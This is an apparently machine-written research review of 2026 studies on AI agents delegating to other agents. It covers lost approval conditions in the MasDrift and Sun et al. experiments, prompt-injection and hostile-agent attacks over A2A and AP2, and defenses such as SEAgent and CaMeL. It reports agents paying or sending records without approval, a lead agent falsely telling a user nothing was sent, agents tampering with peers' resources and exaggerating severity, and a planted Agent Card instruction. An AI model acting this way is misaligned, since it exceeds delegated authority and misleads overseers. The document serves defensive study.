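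The evidence is strongest for the cryptography. Adriana López-Alt wrote complete security proofs for three versions of macaroons, and Birgisson and colleagues built and measured a prototype. The newer chain designs have had little independent testing, and the evidence for them is mainly specifications and implementers' accounts of their own work. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

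## Experiments on constraints lost between cooperating agents

A credential can show the bank that vendor B may only load drafts, but much of what the finance manager wants is passed along in messages between agents. In 2026, several research groups measured what is lost in those messages when every agent cooperates and nobody plants hostile text. The largest experiment, *MasDrift*, used 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support.

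Each task requires some preparation and reserves certain actions for the user. In one task, which closely resembles the payment example, the agents have to validate pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but they may not issue a payment, notify a vendor or post to the ledger until the user approves. The agents have tools for these reserved actions as well as for the permitted work, so in the undefended runs only the instruction stops them from acting without approval.

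### Nine ways to arrange the agents

The experimenters gave every task to a single agent, to four peer networks and to four hierarchies. In a peer network, any agent can hand work to any other, and any can finish the job. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide the work and pass it down to workers. With six combinations of models, and runs with and without two defenses, the total comes to 90,000 runs. These are the undefended averages for the five teams in which all agents used the same model:

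| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 to 8 | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

No model working alone took an unauthorized action in more than 1 percent of tasks. Going from two levels to three raised the task completion rate by less than half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorized actions by 8 points. In one version of the two-level hierarchy, one of the four workers was a compliance checker, told to flag anything that exceeded the task's limits. That version took unauthorized actions in 12.6 percent of tasks, which was no better than the ordinary version.

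Depth may not be the only cause. The three-level teams made about 69 tool calls per task, compared with about 15 for the one-level teams, so they had many more chances to call the wrong tool. The experimenters also told workers in a hierarchy to finish their assignment "end-to-end" with all relevant tools, but told peers only to contribute whatever helps. This difference may explain part of the gap between hierarchies and peer networks, but not the rise from one level to three, where the instructions were the same.

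The low rate for single agents also depends on the tasks, which state the user's limits explicitly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Many of these tasks leave the limit implicit, as when a user asks which emails could be deleted and the agent deletes some. Single agents did something unauthorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than under the hostile instructions included in a few tasks (17.6 percent). Delegation therefore adds to a problem that a single agent can already have.

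### A strong lead with weaker workers

*MasDrift* separately measures how often the user's condition goes missing. A language model read the messages between agents and judged whether the condition had become weaker or disappeared before it reached an agent that acted. The results differ sharply from the figures for unauthorized actions:

| Team | Condition weakened or lost | Unauthorized action, all team arrangements | Unauthorized action, hierarchies only |
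|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | 44.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano throughout | 1.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Sol as lead, Nano for the rest | 47.1% | 12.5% | 24.9% |

Sol, the stronger model, often dropped the condition when it restated a task, but as a worker it rarely took the forbidden step anyway. Nano usually passed the condition on, but was more likely to take the forbidden step. The mixed team, in which Sol delegated to Nano, had both weaknesses and did worse than either model alone. Companies have a financial reason to build such teams, since a cheap model can do most of the work under an expensive one, but testing Sol alone would have given them little warning of the problem.

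In one run of the mixed team, a doctor wanted a cardiology note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring physician. Sol wrote a detailed handoff of about 1,700 characters. In it, Sol told the team to mark the note for signature but did not tell them to hold it until the doctor had signed. The next supervisor passed on an empty message. Three workers then sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system.

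The test software partly caused the empty message, because it automatically forwarded whatever the sender had last written, even if that was nothing. An A2A message must have some content, so this exact failure is less likely between vendors, but A2A would accept Sol's 1,700 characters.

Missing conditions can't explain all of the unauthorized actions. Three-level teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro overstepped in 23 percent of tasks, but the judge found the condition weakened or lost in only 1 percent. In nearly all the tasks where they overstepped, the condition seems to have reached a worker that acted against it. The judge missed about one in six losses in a comparison with human labels, which is far too few to explain the difference. Better handoffs would help a team led by Sol much more than one made of Gemini agents.

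### Most losses at the first handoff

*MasDrift* found that when the condition was lost, this happened at the first handoff between agents in 88 percent of cases. The share was lower in three-level hierarchies (72 percent) and for DeepSeek V4 Flash (53 percent).

This doesn't fit the assumption in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that every hop loses the same share of intent. With three hops and a 3 percent loss at each, the first hop would account for about 34 percent of all losses (0.03 / 0.087). Even if each hop lost 18 percent, which would bring the total close to Sol's, the first would account for only 40 percent. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a study of what agents retain when they delegate, also assumes equal retention at every level but calls this an idealization.

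About three quarters of the recorded losses come from teams that Sol led, so the pooled figure mostly reflects how Sol restates a task. Some of the counts are also odd. Sol's count fits 200 tasks per arrangement rather than 600, and the count for Qwen3.7 Plus is about 13 times what its reported loss rate implies. Leaving Qwen out only lowers the result from 88 to 87 percent.

Other kinds of information get lost later in the chain. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a sales team discussing a discount nobody had approved yet. The discussion was followed by a summary, a customer database entry, a forecast and finally an email to the customer. Of 146 summaries, 137 misstated how firmly things had been established. Only 3 misstated whether the discount had been approved, but 43 of 150 database entries did. Of the 150 emails to customers, 38 were wrong about the approval or about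 whether anyone had requested it.

The approval most often changed first in the database's status field. Structured fields therefore don't guarantee that a condition survives, since an agent still has to choose what to enter.

For the 40 payments, the best single message to check is probably the one from vendor A's assistant to vendor B. The manager's company has a contract with vendor A, so it could insist on seeing that message or on having the manager's own words attached to it.

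### Still mentioned, no longer binding

A condition can also lose its effect while its words remain in the message. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this "constraint drift", which they define as a safety constraint's loss of "operational force" as agents work. A constraint has this force if it meets four conditions:

- It is available at the moment of action.
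- It is attached to the authority under which the agent acts.
- Someone or something can check it against what the action would really do.
- An investigator can reconstruct afterwards how it applied.

The statement "The manager normally approves these" still mentions approval but meets none of the other conditions. Li and colleagues list several places where drift occurs, including memory, delegation, messages and tools, records, and training that rewards finished tasks. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers a vocabulary and a proposed design more than measurements.

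Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested one part of this directly. In their experiment, one model reviews a request and correctly finds something that should stop it, such as a missing approval. Another model writes the handoff, and an executor that can't see the original policy chooses an action. Sun and colleagues describe the blocker with four fields, z = (s, q, o, f):

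- s is the instruction to stop. In the payment example, this is "do not pay".
- q is the unmet prerequisite, the manager's approval.
- o is the owner, the person who can resolve it. Here that is the manager.
- f is the fallback, something the agent may do meanwhile, such as leaving the batch as a draft and asking.

They ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. When the handoff carried the blocker unchanged, it always survived and no executor chose a forbidden action. They then had the handoff writer rework the blocker in five broad ways. The table gives one tested version of each, with the kind of sentence it might produce in the payment example:

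| Rewriting | Possible wording | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated summarizing | "40 payments, approval pending, due today" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitting the blocker into a plan | "Release at 3 p.m. and confirm approval along the way" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated reassurance | "We all see this batch as low-risk" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaving approval to the next agent | "Check on approval if you think it's needed" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
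| Pointing to a precedent | "Last month's batch went out the same way" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated summarizing damaged the blocker most often, but leaving approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. One reason may be that the next agent treats a vague duty to check as permission to decide.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs. After the experimenters restored all four fields, this fell to 0 percent, and the share of runs in which the executor recognized the blocker rose from 6.2 to 99.2 percent.

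The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, the rate of forbidden actions was 81.2 percent without repair, 73.4 percent after restoring only the prerequisite, and 0 percent after restoring only the stop label. An agent can read that approval is missing and still pay, because the message doesn't include an instruction not to pay without approval.

A different fix told the executor to check for authorization but did not repair the damaged handoffs. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, and to 0 with a stricter prompt. But 95.3 percent of the handoffs were still damaged, so an agent that received one later without such a prompt could still take a forbidden action. A company that counts only forbidden actions would not notice that the handoffs were still damaged.

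These rates are weak evidence of how often cooperating agents go wrong on their own, because the experimenters deliberately produced each kind of rewriting. In the repeated-summarizing condition, a single model simulated all the handoffs in one response. The experimenters also told the executors to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop at an explicit blocker and not stop for a caveat, so an executor that went ahead after the handoff had turned the blocker into a caveat was following its instructions. Models still varied widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode did so in 58 percent of episodes.

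Handoffs can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines agents that summarize their own history when they run out of room for it, then continue from the summary. In tests on new tasks, two small open models invented a restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries and a permission in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary listed the approval as still in force, with a condition attached.

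False permissions are rare but can have serious effects. When Chu replaced them with neutral text and reran the same situations, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Chu's agents passed notes to their own successors. A second vendor would be even less likely to notice that an approval had lapsed.

### Failures that never reach the top

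Agents also have to pass information back up the chain. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up simple facts, such as the publication years of books. Either one agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator sent each question to a helper and saw only the helper's final answer.

When a web page refused access, the single agent detected this and could try another source. It still answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52 to 54 percent when helpers were used. In one case, the orchestrator told a helper to use the World Bank's website. The helper couldn't open it and didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

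Orchestrators also added false details to the questions. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 sent a helper to find the release year of a song with that title. The helper correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, but the user had asked about the novel. Errors like this were common for facts more recent than the model's training. On economic growth figures for 2025, GPT-5 was right 89 percent of the time when it searched directly and 35 percent of the time when it had to delegate.

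Telling helpers to report pages they could not open had mixed results. On the same growth figures, when delegation was mandatory, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35 to 44 percent, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73 to 64 percent.

This experiment concerns accuracy rather than permission, but the same failure could affect the invoice check. If vendor B's agent cannot open 6 of the 40 purchase orders and answers "validated" anyway, the manager will approve payments that nobody has compared with an order, even though no agent in the chain has exceeded its permissions.

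The final report can be wrong about permissions as well. In a *MasDrift* run, a school had asked for a child's immunization record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anything went out. Two worker agents sent the record to the school, and the lead agent then told the user that nothing had been sent.

A filter on the final answer would not help much in such cases. Li and colleagues applied filters to 4,979 recorded runs from a privacy benchmark. Filtering only the final output cut leaks in that output from 27.2 to 2.9 percent of runs, but private data still appeared in messages between agents in 68.8 percent of runs. Checking internal messages and memory too would have cut total exposure from 68.9 to 5.7 percent. Because the runs had already been recorded, these figures don't show how agents would have responded to the missing data.

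### Two places to keep the user's policy

*MasDrift* also tests two ways of enforcing the user's limits with software. Both begin by having a separate language model turn the user's request u and the list of available tools T into a policy:

P₀ = Compile(u, T)

The policy has one rule for each tool t, written ⟨t, s, z⟩. The scope s describes what the agents may use the tool on, and the stage z says whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never. When an agent makes a call c, the software computes

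M(c; P) = max(ρ, ζ).

Here ρ is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage gives ζ, which is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The software allows the call if the result is 0, asks the user if it is 1, and refuses the call if it is 2. In the vendor-payment task, drafting the batch scores max(0, 0) = 0, so the software allows it. Issuing a payment from that batch scores max(0, 1) = 1, so the software asks the user. Drafting a batch for some other set of payments scores max(2, 0) = 2, so the software refuses.

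The defenses differ in which policy they consult. The first, called Source, checks every call against the original policy, which it stores outside the chain of agents:

v(c) = M(c; P₀)

The second, called Chain, passes a policy along with each handoff hᵢ, which can only keep or narrow it. After k handoffs, the software checks the call against the policy that has arrived:

Pᵢ₊₁ = Atten(Pᵢ, hᵢ) ⊑ Pᵢ

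v(c) = M(c; Pₖ)

The table shows the share of tasks with an unauthorized action and the share of attempted calls that the task required but the defense blocked:

| Models | Unauthorized, no defense | Unauthorized, Source | Unauthorized, Chain | Required calls blocked, Source | Required calls blocked, Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
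| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Sol lead, Nano for the rest | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 51.7% |

Chain nearly eliminated unauthorized actions, but it also blocked much of the work, lowering the share of completed tasks in the mixed team by 36.3 percentage points. Source lowered task completion by at most 4.5 points in any team and 1.6 points overall. It also added 7 to 19 percent to the agents' token use, compared with 16 to 42 percent for Chain.

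Most of the remaining unauthorized actions under Source were ones it had flagged for the user. No real user took part, and the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the experimenters rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every request, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1 percent or less. Completion dropped by a further 1.1 points at most, except for Sol, which lost 5.8. With a real user, the results would presumably fall between these two cases, depending on how carefully the user read the requests.

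Chain's result is a problem for designs built on attenuation. The policy never grew at any hop, as those designs require, but in two of the six teams the software still blocked more than half of the attempted calls that the tasks needed. Attenuation limits how much authority an agent can receive but doesn't ensure that it receives enough for its task. If vendor A's assistant narrows the policy to "compare invoices with orders" because that is vendor B's specialty, vendor B can no longer load the draft batch, and no later agent can restore the missing permission. A company that kept running into this would be tempted to grant far more authority at the start, which would undo much of the benefit.

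In *MasDrift*, a language model chose each new limit from the subtask and the next agent's role, without seeing the user's request. Muruaga's software instead intersects scopes that somebody defined beforehand, and a person can write the restrictions in a token such as a macaroon. *MasDrift* tested neither approach, so its result is not evidence against the cryptography of such tokens or Muruaga's proof that reach never grows. One of Chain's rules may also have made its results worse. When branches of work come back together, Chain keeps only what every branch's policy allows. If one agent's policy covers invoices 1 to 20 and another's covers 21 to 40, the combined policy covers none.

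Passing permissions along with a request can work well when no agent has to choose them. Ma and colleagues tested a setup in which an assistant asks a specialist agent for information for a user. The specialist can see restricted records that the user may not see, such as performance ratings, which makes it a potential confused deputy. Across ten models, restricted data reached the user in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but never did. Ma and colleagues then made the user's verified permissions travel with the request. In 20 new runs with one model setup, no restricted data got out and the user still received an answer every time. Twenty runs is a small test, but the contrast with Chain makes sense, because the user's permissions were the same at the end as at the beginning.

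### From one operator to several companies

Stojanovska and colleagues let their agents search the live web, but the other experiments used simulated tools or recorded runs. Most of the new runs took place in systems with one operator. *MasDrift*'s agents shared one set of tools and one message format, and each combination of task, team and defense ran only once. A chain of separate vendors might do better, because a bank applies its own payment rules regardless of the message it receives. It might also do worse, because vendors can use the same word to mean different things and can't inspect each other's work.

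The advantage of checking calls against the original request would probably be harder to get between companies. None of the experiments tested this, but Source works only if the software making the decision has the manager's request or a policy derived from it, and at the bank it would usually have neither. Surapani and colleagues describe how a call can arrive with a valid credential but no remaining connection to what the user authorized.

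The company could send the manager's request along the chain. The manager would have to sign it so that no vendor could alter it, and every vendor could read it, including any parts meant only for the finance team. Alternatively, the bank could query a policy service at the manager's company before each action, but Reece's requirements try to avoid such calls.

Compiling the policy would also be difficult because the function Compile(u, T) needs the list of tools, and A2A lets vendor B and the bank keep their tools hidden. *MasDrift* requires the user's confirmation for any tool without a valid rule. If the same applied to every hidden tool at every vendor, the manager would have to answer many requests.

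A narrower version looks more feasible. The bank could publish the few operations that matter, such as loading a draft and releasing a payment, and the company could sign a policy for just those. The bank would then hold the 40 payments until the manager approved them, even if every message between the agents had omitted the approval requirement. The bank still would not know whether vendor B had opened all the purchase orders.

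## Experiments with hostile or misleading agents

An agent can also work against its caller, either because its operator built it to or because someone has taken it over. In late 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, demonstrated this over A2A. It connected a financial assistant, which could read a user's portfolio and buy shares, to a research assistant that the team had made malicious.

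The user asked for a briefing on market news, and the financial assistant delegated this to the research assistant. Before delivering the briefing, the research assistant used the open session to send further messages. In the first demonstration, it asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the extra messages led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that nobody had ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news briefing.

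Authentication could not have prevented this, because the research assistant was the agent that the financial assistant meant to call. A signed Agent Card helps expose impostors, but it can't show that a genuine agent has turned hostile. The financial assistant was at fault because it used the user's authority to satisfy requests from the agent it had called, which made it a confused deputy. Vendor B's agent could similarly ask vendor A's assistant for bank details that the invoice check doesn't require.

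Palo Alto Networks does not consider this a flaw in A2A, since any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation allows the same attack. It recommends that users confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that no model can influence, and that callers compare each incoming message with the original request. The company had not seen the technique in real attacks, and two demonstrations do not show how often an assistant would comply.

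Signing individual messages has a similar limit. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried 14 kinds of attack on a team of six agents that analyzed financial documents. Signatures and records of origin reduced the success rate of attacks sent between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent. But in one of these attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, which it would normally sign with its own valid key. The 2.8 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well signatures would work against a hostile vendor.

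### Valid signatures on manipulated purchases

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), signed mandates record what an agent may buy. AP2's security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports an early test of a shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a merchant hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without the instructions. In another test, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. The attacks changed what the agent did before anyone signed, so they did not break any signature.

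In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test on the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2, with an honest user and a dishonest merchant.

| What the merchant's text changed | Attacks that succeeded | Why valid signatures didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 90% of 50 | The lookup happens before any mandate exists |
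| The contents or price of the cart | 56% of 50 | The parties signed the cart after the change |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chose | 73.3% of 90 | The cart correctly listed a real product at its real price |

The attack on product choice used a false claim about a product's availability or replacement rather than a command. A filter that looks for commands would miss the claim, and a model trained to ignore commands in product descriptions may still treat it as true.

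The mandates do protect purchases after signing. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the purchase and payment mandates both contain a digest of the same checkout, so nobody can apply the payment to a different cart. Limits also work when someone fills them in, but the sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked left those fields empty. They later applied another sample agent's limits to manipulated carts from 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item because their totals had not risen.

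Louck and colleagues also built a defense that ties each lookup of payment details to the logged-in user and compares the signed cart with the listing the agent saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms, but accepted all 68 carts in which the merchant had only swayed the agent's choice. A further rule required confirmation whenever the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68, along with all 16 legitimate premium purchases for which the user had stated no budget. The defense works without the merchant's cooperation, but it requires changes at the company that holds the payment details and a shopping agent that records the listing honestly.

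The limits in a mandate can be wrong. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. Developers had loosened the instructions of the agent that checks mandates against the user's request. The merchant's terms and price quote then led the system to propose a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who received the money. The user approved it after reading that the extra $30 was headroom for checkout, and the merchant charged $80 under a valid mandate.

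Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. One threat is that when a marketplace signs under its own name, the mandate can hide the seller that set the price and terms.

### Harm through an allowed action

An agent can also harm another party without being hostile or exceeding the task assigned to it. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) placed two agents running the same model in a shared system, either a software release pipeline or a queue of security incidents. A written record assigned certain resources to each agent, but the software let either agent change the other's. Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other.

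The main experiment used the release pipeline and varied three things: whether the reward depended on beating the other agent, whether a list of possible actions included one against the other agent, and whether that list stated the benefit. The table shows how many of 52 runs included an action on the other agent's resources:

| Reward | Action listed | Benefit stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
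|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative result | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative result | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout, so permission alone didn't produce the behavior. A company could reduce the risk by not rewarding agents for beating one another and by not drawing their attention to actions they could take against other agents' work.

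Kanchi tested eight models. In smaller experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never overstepped in 100 combined runs. In one of the same conditions, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each overstepped in 9 of 10 runs. The newer models mostly cited harm or unfairness when they refused, and only about 28 percent of their refusals mentioned whose resource it was, so they might be less careful when an unauthorized action looks harmless. GPT-6 Astra also never overstepped, but it returned no text on more than 90 percent of calls, so this result is not good evidence of restraint.

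Kanchi then tested two defenses in the incident queue. Each agent had to resolve its own incident before a deadline, and both needed a shared slot that went to the more severe incident. The first defense was a monitor that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the caller. The second was a smaller language model that judged each action against the same assignments.

Without a defense, Sonnet 4.5 overstepped in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Sonnet runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. Both defenses, a monitor and a judge, stopped all the overstepping. The other agent missed no deadlines with the monitor and one with the judge.

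In that run, an agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident and taken the slot. The monitor would have allowed this too, because it checks only whose resource an action changes, and the agent was changing its own. The judge likewise approved calls that named only the caller's resources. Agents also exaggerated severity in a few other runs with a defense, but without causing a missed deadline. A defense could catch these cases only if it had independent evidence of how severe each incident was.

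The bank could run such a monitor on its own if it knew which accounts each agent was handling. The monitor would keep vendor B out of another customer's batch, but the bank would also have to check due dates to stop vendor B from marking its own batch as urgent to get ahead of that customer.

### Rules that follow the flow between agents

Checking each action separately misses an untrusted agent that works through a trusted one. SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that the agents cannot override. As a job runs, SEAgent builds a graph of every message, tool call and data transfer. Developers label the agents, tools and databases beforehand, for example as verified or highly sensitive. One rule says:

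The system should refuse a call to any tool of more than low sensitivity if there is a path to that tool from an unverified agent.

A request from an unverified agent can pass through any number of trusted agents. In a demonstration, a web-browsing agent from an outside source asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traced the request back to the unverified browsing agent and refused it.

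On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. In a separate test of ordinary work by single agents, it raised false alarms on 5.1 percent of tasks that used three or more tools and on none that used one or two.

The evidence for chains is much thinner. The smart-lock case is a single example, and Ji and colleagues switched off the security rules when they measured how well teams of agents completed ordinary work, so they did not measure how much legitimate delegation the rules would block. In the payment example, the rules could block a lot. If the company labels vendor B as unverified, the rule above stops the assistant from using any sensitive tool after reading vendor B's answer. Labeling vendor B as verified would avoid this, but the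 rule would no longer protect against vendor B.

Like Muruaga's gateway, SEAgent protects a whole chain only if it can observe every agent. If only vendor A adopted SEAgent, it could control what vendor A's assistant does with vendor B's answers, but it would not observe vendor B's call to the bank.

### Permissions tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* checks each action's purpose, operation, data labels and destination against the agent's grant, and checks that nobody has revoked an earlier grant in the chain. In 45 workflows under attack, with agents built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, these checks reduced leaks from 38 to 9 without blocking legitimate work.

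All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. *DelegateGuard* proves that no monitor that ignores content can distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret if everything else about them matches. In a related test, a filter that examined content stopped all leaks but let agents complete only 20 percent of legitimate tasks.

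The grants also have to be correct. When the experimenters added one unnecessary external destination to the grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. In all 30, the monitor correctly allowed the transfer because the grant permitted it.

In the main comparisons, a plain list of allowed destinations leaked as often as *DelegateGuard*, which uses more detailed permissions. In other cases, *DelegateGuard* blocked all ten attempts to act after the user had canceled the task or to send the wrong data to an approved destination, while the list allowed all ten.

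A company can use this defense for its own agents if it routes every action through the monitor and closes other network connections. The defense would also cover vendor B's agents only if vendor B ran a compatible monitor or the bank enforced the grant itself.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that systems must enforce that separation outside the model. A design called CaMeL does this with two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request without reading untrusted material, while the other processes that material but cannot change the plan.

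*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to chains of agents. Text from untrusted sources cannot enter the instructions that one agent's planner gives to the next. If every agent follows the design, only the user's request and other trusted information determine which plans are possible.

Untrusted data can still determine which part of the plan runs. Suppose the plan is to load the batch if all 40 invoices pass and to ask the manager if they don't. A false "passed" would get the batch loaded, although it could not add a new kind of payment to the plan. Untrusted data can also supply a wrong value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL on a task in which a homeowner wanted to give a daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text substituted another ID, and the system gave the attacker access while following exactly the steps the homeowner had requested.

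The guarantee covers the whole chain only if every agent follows the design, but vendor A would benefit even if it alone adopted it. Vendor B's replies could then no longer add steps to the assistant's plan, which should prevent an unrequested purchase like the one in Unit 42's demonstration. Vendor B's own agent would still be exposed to hostile invoices.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another defense that one company can adopt alone. The firewall converts an outside agent's message into a fixed set of fields, checks them with ordinary code and discards the rest of the message. Vendor A's assistant might receive only an order number and a verdict for each invoice, which would leave no room for persuasion or extra requests, though the verdict could still be false.

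Paul and Nandy tested a looser filter at each agent's boundary, which checked message formats and used a classifier to detect instructions. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks through documents and other tool outputs from 43 to 9.5 percent. The classifier's false-positive rate was 2.3 percent.

### How far the attack rates apply

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. In tests by Louck and colleagues, the false claim about a product swayed 17 Google models in 23.3 to 73.3 percent of trials, GPT-5.5 in 41.1 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2 percent. Neither price nor general ability reliably predicted resistance. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the worst result among the three, so their findings are harder to apply today.

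An attack's success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Louck and colleagues revised the wording of their attack on payment details twice, and its success rate against the same model rose from 32 to 60 and then 90 percent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past 12 recent defenses by adapting to them. A zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks, such as SEAgent's, is therefore weaker evidence of security than it looks. Rules enforced outside the model should hold up better as attacks change, provided that the labels are right and no action bypasses the rules.

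How misleading text reaches an agent can affect whether the agent follows it. Louck and colleagues tested Google's consumer assistant with one misleading sentence about a product. It resisted the sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 when the assistant read it on a web page.

That assistant was a real product, but most of the other experiments used agents the researchers set up themselves. Unit 42 built both sides of its A2A session, and Kanchi's two agents ran the same model. Louck and colleagues ran all four AP2 roles on their own computers. None of these experiments included a working bank, whose fraud checks might stop a payment that every agent in the chain had accepted.

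## Deployed systems and reported incidents

More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google had named just over 50 partners at the launch a year earlier. In August 2026, the A2A Protocol project repeated the figure of 150 and said that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms.

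A much lower figure appeared in November in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, an explainer for a marketing news site. Rijo (2026) writes in a picture caption that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol.

The project counts supporters, and a company can support a standard without sending a task over it. Rijo counts users in a group of 22, but the caption doesn't name the firms or define use. Neither figure measures how often one company's agent gives work to another's. A count of A2A users includes companies that use it only between their own departments and leaves out those that connect their agents to other companies' in some other way. Rijo reports, for example, that an advertising trade body's reference agents for buying and selling ad space rely mainly on MCP and use A2A only for conversational queries.

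### Agents that anyone can find

Scans of the public internet give a better idea of scale. In July 2026, the consultancy API Evangelist (2026) looked for Agent Cards at 22,341 web hosts connected with API providers. About 20,000 hosts answered, and 65 providers had a card, or roughly 0.3 percent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a scan of 36.1 million domains that found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

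Both scans miss agents that companies share privately. A company can put its card in a private registry or give a partner the address, and vendor A might well reach vendor B that way. The larger scan also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so it may have excluded agents on older versions.

Two reviewers read all 310 cards and classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and includes, amid ordinary marketing text, a line saying that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" when anyone recommends such agents. A person would skim past this as sales talk, but a model choosing an agent might follow it. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so any of the 282 agents with harmless cards could still misbehave once called.

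Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had nine language models screen the cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 problem cards and 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 problem cards but also 129 harmless ones, so a company relying on it would turn away nearly half of the legitimate agents.

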